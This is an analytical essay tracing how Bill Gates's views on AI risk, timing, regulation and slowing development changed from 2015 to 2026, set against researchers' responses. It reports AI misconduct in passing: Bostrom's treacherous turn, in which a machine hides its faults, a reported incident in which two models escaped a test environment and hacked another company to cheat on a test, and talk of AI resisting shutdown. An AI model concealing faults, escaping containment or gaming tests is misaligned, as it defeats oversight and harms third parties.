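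These answers are mostly about timing, as Popular Science noted, and they hardly conflict with Gates on that point, since he had put the danger decades away. Saying that nothing alarming is close is a good reply to Musk's deleted comment about a five-year timeframe, but not to Gates's Reddit answer.

LeCun also had an argument that did not depend on dates. He distinguished intelligence from autonomy, since a machine can be very good at a task without acting on its own initiative. That distinction is reassuring only as long as developers choose not to build autonomous systems. In a passage Muehlhauser reproduces on his website, LeCun argued that a takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes" together with no regard for safety. He compared it to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. This is a serious objection if engineers can see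 the faults in time. Bostrom's treacherous turn is meant to show that they might not, because a machine could have reason to hide them.

Supporters of the warnings could point out that AI researchers had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter. CNET did so, conceding that Musk was no expert but noting that hundreds of researchers in the field had signed too. The letter lists its early signatories in order of signing. Dietterich is second, Horvitz is third, and the four people Popular Science cited, George, Phoenix, LeCun and Bengio, are all among the first thirteen. Weld's name appears further down.

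But the letter was mild enough for a sceptic to sign. George (2016) later described it as a contribution on matters such as legal frameworks for self-driving cars and verification methods. He then praised what superintelligent AI could do about climate change and disease, and complained about media hype.

A better reply came later in 2015, in the Slate Star Codex blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. It quoted the Popular Science article and complained that journalists kept returning to the same few sceptics. It listed ten living researchers who had made strong statements about superintelligence or its risks, and added Alan Turing and Irving Good. Stuart Russell, one of the ten, had written that increasingly capable machines with the wrong values could cause "perhaps even species-ending problems". Another was Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning,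 in which machines learn from rewards. Sutton had warned that "superintelligent slaves" would become "superintelligent adversaries".

The blog's author chose these people for their opinions, so the list cannot show what most researchers thought. But their views are enough to disprove the claim in Popular Science's headline, "A.I. researchers know better", as a statement about the whole field. The same post cited a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in which AI researchers gave on average a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. Researchers who took the idea seriously may have been more likely to reply, but the dates are close to those that Gates's remarks imply, which suggests that some AI researchers also considered his timescale plausible.

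The post also said sceptics usually argued that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning research would be foolish. Its author agreed with both points and thought the leaders of the movement to reduce AI risk did too. Gates had said much the same to Levy.

There is a more basic difficulty with the objection. Whether an argument is sound does not depend on who repeats it. Gates had taken much of his case from Bostrom, and anyone who wanted to refute it had to say which step failed. Dietterich tried to do this in an essay for the website Edge. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, mocked the idea that researchers were handling a kind of "Smartonium", which would explode once enough of it was in one place. That is an objection to a particular mechanism, and it would carry the same weight if Dietterich had been a plumber. (It would not dispose of the argument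 Gates made at Boao, which relies on the speed and memory of computers and needs no chain reaction.)

Expertise still matters for judging how soon something will happen or how hard it is to build. The Reddit answer contains no argument that a reader could check. On its own, it rests on Gates's word, and Popular Science had good reason to call it "unsupported". That criticism is much weaker when applied to what Gates said at Boao two months later.

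### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio remained sceptical for years. In January 2016 he told MIT Technology Review that machines were still far from understanding language, which he thought would require them to read a paragraph and answer any question about it as a person would. A commenter in the online discussion *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* wrote that Bengio and LeCun both thought advanced AI was far off but approved of work on long-term safety, which is consistent with their having signed the letter. As late as 2022, in a post on his website titled *Superintelligence*, Bengio responded to newspaper forecasts that machines would surpass the brain by 2029. He wrote that the best researchers "cannot seriously make such predictions" outside science fiction.

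In 2023 he signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". He has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on making AI reliable and safe. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* lists him as its founder at a panel in Davos in January 2026, where he and other researchers discussed alternative ways to develop AI. His scepticism in 2016 was based on what machines could not yet do, and language models now pass the reading test he described, which alone would be a reason for him to reconsider.

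After Geoffrey Hinton also began to warn publicly in 2023, critics could no longer object that the people raising the alarm knew nothing about AI. Fortune (2023) quoted a different complaint from Margaret Mitchell, a researcher forced out of Google. She said that Hinton was skipping over discrimination, hate speech and other present harms to worry about "something farther off". Dietterich and Horvitz made a similar objection in 2015.

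LeCun did not change his mind in the same way. "AI sucks," he told an audience at Brown University (2026) in April 2026. He said systems that handle language fool people into thinking they are smart but are "completely helpless" in the physical world. He also said everybody in the field was now talking about agentic systems, which take actions in the world. By then, developers were trying to build the autonomy he had distinguished from intelligence in 2015.

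## How the 2015 answer compares with what Gates said later

Gates's 2015 Reddit answer made separate claims about what the danger was, when it would come and who was ignoring it, and he later revised some of these far more than others. This makes him harder to classify than Bengio, who publicly changed his mind about AI risk.

### What the danger was

In the 2015 answer, Gates based his concern only on the strength of the intelligence. In his next AMA, on 8 March 2016, a user cited Musk's and Hawking's support for regulating AI and asked whether people would ever be unable to control their own machines. Gates (2016), in *I’m Bill Gates, co-chair of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, replied that he shared the two men's view that dangers arise "when a few people control a platform with extreme intelligence". Here the danger comes from the people who own the machine. He described the dangers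 in terms of "power and eventually control", which could mean that the owners would control everyone else or that they would lose control of the machine. The headline of the World Economic Forum's *Bill Gates on Reddit* (2016) presented him as simply agreeing with Musk and Hawking about AI.

In the same session Gates said he worried about small groups of terrorists using nuclear or biological means to kill millions, but he did not connect this with AI. In January 2026 he wrote that a non-government group might use open-source AI tools to design a biological weapon, and called this "an even greater risk than a naturally caused pandemic", according to Fortune (2026). By August he put the risk of bioterrorism at about 50 times that of a natural pandemic, Tech Brew reported.

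In September Gates told the television programme *Meet the Press* that AI was powerful enough to "drive events that cause a billion deaths". Osmonbekov (2026), in *'A billion deaths'*, reported that Gates considered this "imminent risk" more serious than the longer-term risk of humans losing control of AI systems. Gates also said that a kill switch would not be enough and that authorities would need records of how people were using the models, because the immediate problem was the user.

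This is misuse, meaning people deliberately using AI to do harm, and it was not one of the two threats he had described to Levy in 2015. He kept writing about the second of those, strong AI with conflicting goals, for years, but always as a distant concern. In an essay published in March 2023 and reprinted as *The Age of AI has Begun*, he acknowledged that AI might run out of control. In a passage quoted by BroBible, he added that the problem was "no more urgent today" than before the advances of the previous few months.

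Four months later, Gates set superintelligence aside in *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. He said the essay did not cover an AI that could learn any subject or task, which might be "a decade or a century" away. He asked what would happen if such a "super AI" set its own goals. But he argued that worrying about these questions should not replace work on the immediate risks, as WRAL TechWire (2023) reported. He described those risks, which included deepfakes, job losses, biased systems and the effect on schools, as "real but manageable" and did not say this about superintelligence.

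In August 2026 Gates told GeekWire that he had expected lack of control to be "many years from now", but that "we're seeing lack of control" already. He counted it among five thresholds that people in the industry had once said would make them stop and think. The others were making bioweapons easier to build, making cyberattacks easier to launch, creating machines that people become emotionally dependent on, and wiping out large numbers of jobs. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said in GeekWire's longer account of the interview.

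Recent evidence supported the claim about control. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the test. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) described the incident but noted that Gates cited no specific example in the essay he published in August. In the GeekWire interview, Gates relied on Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research, who had said that developers understand less of what happens inside their systems as the systems improve.

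Gates said in August that people were already seeing lack of control, but in September he said it was the more distant risk. This is slightly odd, but he probably meant failures of differing severity. He wrote in his August essay that AI systems "already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend". According to Osmonbekov, he did not think AI could yet seize computers and resist attempts to shut it down.

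### Whether to slow down

Gates reversed himself most clearly on the pace of AI development. In January 2015 he told Levy that he was against slowing AI down, and he gave no reason.

In a May 2023 interview with the broadcaster ABC, Gates opposed an open letter, signed by Musk and more than 1,000 others, that had asked for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. He argued that only the "good guys" would pause, and that they would then fall behind people willing to use AI for cyberattacks, according to Bove (2023), in *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk’s call to pause new A.I. research*. His objection applies to a pause that only some developers observe, and leaves open whether a pause that everyone observed would be a good thing.

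In Next Big Idea Club's June 2024 interview, *Bill Gates Says Superhuman AI May Be Closer Than You Think*, the interviewer asked Gates directly whether AI was moving too fast. "If we knew how to slow it down," he said, a lot of people would probably consider doing so. But he saw no plausible way to do it, given the incentives of individuals, companies and governments. He did not say whether he wanted to slow it down himself.

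In August 2026, Gates wrote that he "would likely support" a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, but that he did not expect to see one. Fried (2026) quoted both sentences in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*. His doubt that a slowdown was feasible had hardly changed since 2023, but he now leaned towards supporting one.

He went a little further on 4 December 2026, in an open letter to the incoming United States Congress. In the August essay he had written that he had always wished innovation could happen faster, but that with AI his feelings were "more complicated", and in the letter he described them as "different". *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) reports that he also endorsed recent proposals by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

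If Gates meant the latest essay by each, he was agreeing with proposals to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked for government power to block risky training and for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that Altman and Brockman wanted AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Amodei opposes a general pause, so Gates could agree with both essays without supporting a general pause.

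His position on regulation moved in the same direction. In 2016 he said only that he had not seen "any concrete proposal" and that the idea was worth discussing. In the 2026 letter he made proposals of his own. AI companies would have to share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models, and could not release sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove the safeguards. Federal regulators would be able to enforce these rules.

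### When the danger would come

In 2015, Gates forecast that the danger would come "a few decades" after machines took over many jobs, which implied a date of roughly 2045 or later. In his December 2026 letter, *My open letter to Congress about AI*, he gave no date but was plainly thinking of something much nearer. He wrote, "Soon AI will be substantially better than people at most tasks," and added that there was no limit to how much better it could become.

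In August, in the abridged essay printed as *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, Gates had said "many tasks". Neither "many tasks" nor "most tasks" quite matches Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers virtually all domains. But "most tasks" comes close, and certainly describes the second of Gates's two stages.

The gap has been closing fast, by at least one measure. METR, an organisation that independently tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models reached up to 27 hours, more than three ordinary working days, on new, harder tasks, and that the length was doubling about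 every 3.6 months. This makes Gates's "a few decades" look far too long, but it does not establish his claim about most tasks, because METR's tasks are largely software tasks and the 27-hour figure comes from ones with answers that can be checked.

He was also wrong about the order of events. In 2015 he expected machines to take over many jobs well before they became dangerously intelligent, which would have given people decades of practice at managing them. In the letter to Congress, he said the effect on employment was still relatively small, but warned that "many jobs will disappear, some permanently" (Marsano, 2026, *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*). Powerful systems had arrived while most people still had their jobs, and the two stages he had expected to be decades apart now overlap.

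Gates told GeekWire that he "did not expect that a statistical machine would essentially learn to read". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), which carried an interview from The New York Times, reported that technology had stunned him three times. These were the graphical user interface in 1980, a demonstration that OpenAI's leaders gave at his house in 2022, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in 2026.

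His surprise bears on the argument he made at Boao in March 2015, where he expected a machine to become superhuman almost as soon as somebody put the brain's learning algorithm into software. In the June 2024 interview he said that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, was already superhuman in fluency but not in accuracy, and that it could not solve Sudoku puzzles above a certain complexity. He also admitted that he had not predicted that making the models larger would improve them so much. Machines passed people at some things years before others, so there was no single moment of overtaking for everyone to miss.

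### His ten-year forecasts

Gates made several shorter-term forecasts in the 2015 session whose dates have now passed. He wrote that within ten years "vision and speech understanding and translation will be very good". He was right. In June 2024 he said that machine learning had matched human vision and speech recognition, and that a small AI company was giving translation away as an "afterthought free feature". This is Gates's own assessment, but anyone with a phone can confirm most of it.

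Translation is less complete than Gates expected in 2024, when he thought it would cover all African languages within a year. In August 2026 his foundation was still working to make AI models perform as well in African languages as in English, GeekWire reported.

His forecast about robots was less accurate. In 2015 he thought that within ten years they would be able to pick fruit and move hospital patients, and that people would use them "very extensively" once they could see and move easily. A single working prototype would satisfy the first part, so the part about extensive use is a better test. By his own later estimates, that part was several years too early. In 2016 he predicted robots with vision and manipulation "as good as humans" within a decade. In August 2026, after that decade had ended, he wrote that robots were "not as far along as AI". He expected them to begin competing with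 people at some physical tasks, for example in construction and hospitality, by the end of the 2020s. He told GeekWire that capable robots were "only a couple of years" away.

In 2015 Gates pictured machines that did a great deal of work but were not very clever. By 2026 the pattern was the reverse, as machines had become clever sooner than he expected and able to do manual work later. When he told Axios that "the bad stuff is imminent", he made an exception for robots.

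Gates also made two smaller predictions. He told Levy that labour substitution would not be a dramatic problem within ten years, and it was not. In August 2026 he described white-collar jobs as "being hit modestly", with most of the effect on young workers. He also told a Reddit user that programming was "safe for now", which held for about a decade. In 2026 he listed software engineering among the first occupations AI would affect, although he expected cheaper software to create some new demand. He said Claude was in a meaningful sense better at coding than he was.

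In 2015 Gates was helping Microsoft build the Personal Agent, which was supposed to "remember everything". In 2026 he was still looking forward to an agent that would replace separate applications, and he named lasting memory as a key step that developers had not yet taken.

### The people who were not concerned

Gates ended his 2015 answer by saying he did not understand why some people were not concerned. In August 2026 he told Axios, "I don't really know anybody who's not concerned." He was talking about the people who run AI companies, and he named many of them.

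In 2015 Gates could not understand people who saw no problem. By 2026 he was puzzled that people who did see one were doing so little about it, and he told The New York Times that he was in a "state of shock" that there was not more urgency. This time he offered an explanation, saying that when people in the industry admitted the dangers, colleagues told them they were hurting its public relations while it was trying to raise trillions of dollars. Outsiders cannot check his evidence, which is private conversation, but the explanation would account for the gap he described between what executives said in public and what they told him.

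Musk was the only person Gates named as an ally in the Reddit answer. Gates later told GeekWire that AI leaders were all worried, then narrowed this to the ones he knew, "which is basically everybody but Elon". The grammar suggests he meant that Musk was the one leader he did not know well enough to vouch for, not that Musk was the only one without worries.

In September 2017, in a joint interview with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for WSJ. Magazine, Gates said people should not feel that the control problem Musk worried about was imminent. "This is a case where Elon and I disagree," he said. Futurism's *Everyone Has an Opinion* described the remark as part of a wider quarrel in which Mark Zuckerberg had also criticised Musk. In March 2023, Musk called Gates's understanding of AI "limited" (Pringle, 2023, *Elon Musk takes a shot at Bill Gates in ongoing feud*).

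Gates's 2017 remark did not retract "I agree with Elon Musk", because the two men had already disagreed about timing in 2015. In 2017 Gates also said that people should not "blithely ignore the fact that eventually that problem could emerge". VentureBeat (2017), summarising both men's views, wrote that the threat would not come soon, "if at all", but Gates did not express that doubt in the words quoted.

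### A change of mind or a change of emphasis

Osmonbekov wrote in Fortune that Gates "once heralded the age of AI as an optimist", and cited the July 2023 essay as proof. This fairly describes the essay's tone, but it leaves out that Gates had already placed himself in the concerned camp in 2015. The essay is also poor evidence of his views on superintelligence, because it doesn't discuss the subject. Pringle's phrase in the same magazine, "self-professed optimist", is more accurate if it refers to what AI could do for medicine and poor countries. Gates has remained hopeful about that, and in 2026 he still expected AI to do more good than harm in the poorest countries.

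There is good evidence that only his emphasis changed. The worry about conflicting goals that he described to Levy in 2015 reappears in both of his 2023 essays. In the first, he listed books by Bostrom and Tegmark among three that had shaped his thinking, according to the forum post *[Linkpost] GatesNotes*. On 30 May 2023, he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction. He had not taken up the phrase "existential threat" on Reddit, but he signed a statement that used the word "extinction" less than two months before publishing the second essay, which supposedly shows him as an optimist. According to Royle (2024), Gates said on his podcast in February 2024 that he would ask a visitor from 2100 whether AI had doomed or helped humanity.

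On this reading, Gates always thought superintelligence would be dangerous when it came, and he talked about it less while it seemed far off. He would then become more alarmed as it seemed closer, even if he had changed his mind only about the date. This could also explain his reversal on slowing down, since he would have seen little reason to slow down when superintelligence seemed decades away but might see one if it were only a few years away.

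But the date does not explain everything, because Gates also changed his mind about whether past innovations are a useful guide to AI. In July 2023 history was his main reason for confidence. He wrote that many of the problems AI caused had precedents, and that schools had coped with the pocket calculator. In August 2026 he called comparisons with past innovations misleading, because earlier technologies created new work that needed human thought, while AI can replace the thought itself. By December he was calling the comparison with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading".

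He changed his mind about work too. In March 2015 he had thought that labour substitution ought to be solvable. Gates (2026), in *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, wanted governments to have a plan for the upheaval, and he predicted "far fewer" jobs if they did not intervene. He proposed reserving some occupations for people and taxing the use of AI. (The tax was not entirely new, as he had suggested taxing robots nine years before.)

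The evidence therefore suggests that Gates changed his mind about timing, employment and the value of speed, but not about whether superintelligence is dangerous. He told GeekWire it was "very unnatural" for him to think that innovation might be a net negative "if it's not managed properly". In 2015 he had set almost the same condition when he said that machines doing jobs "should be positive if we manage it well". By August 2026 he thought people were not managing it well, and he told Axios that on the current course there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome".
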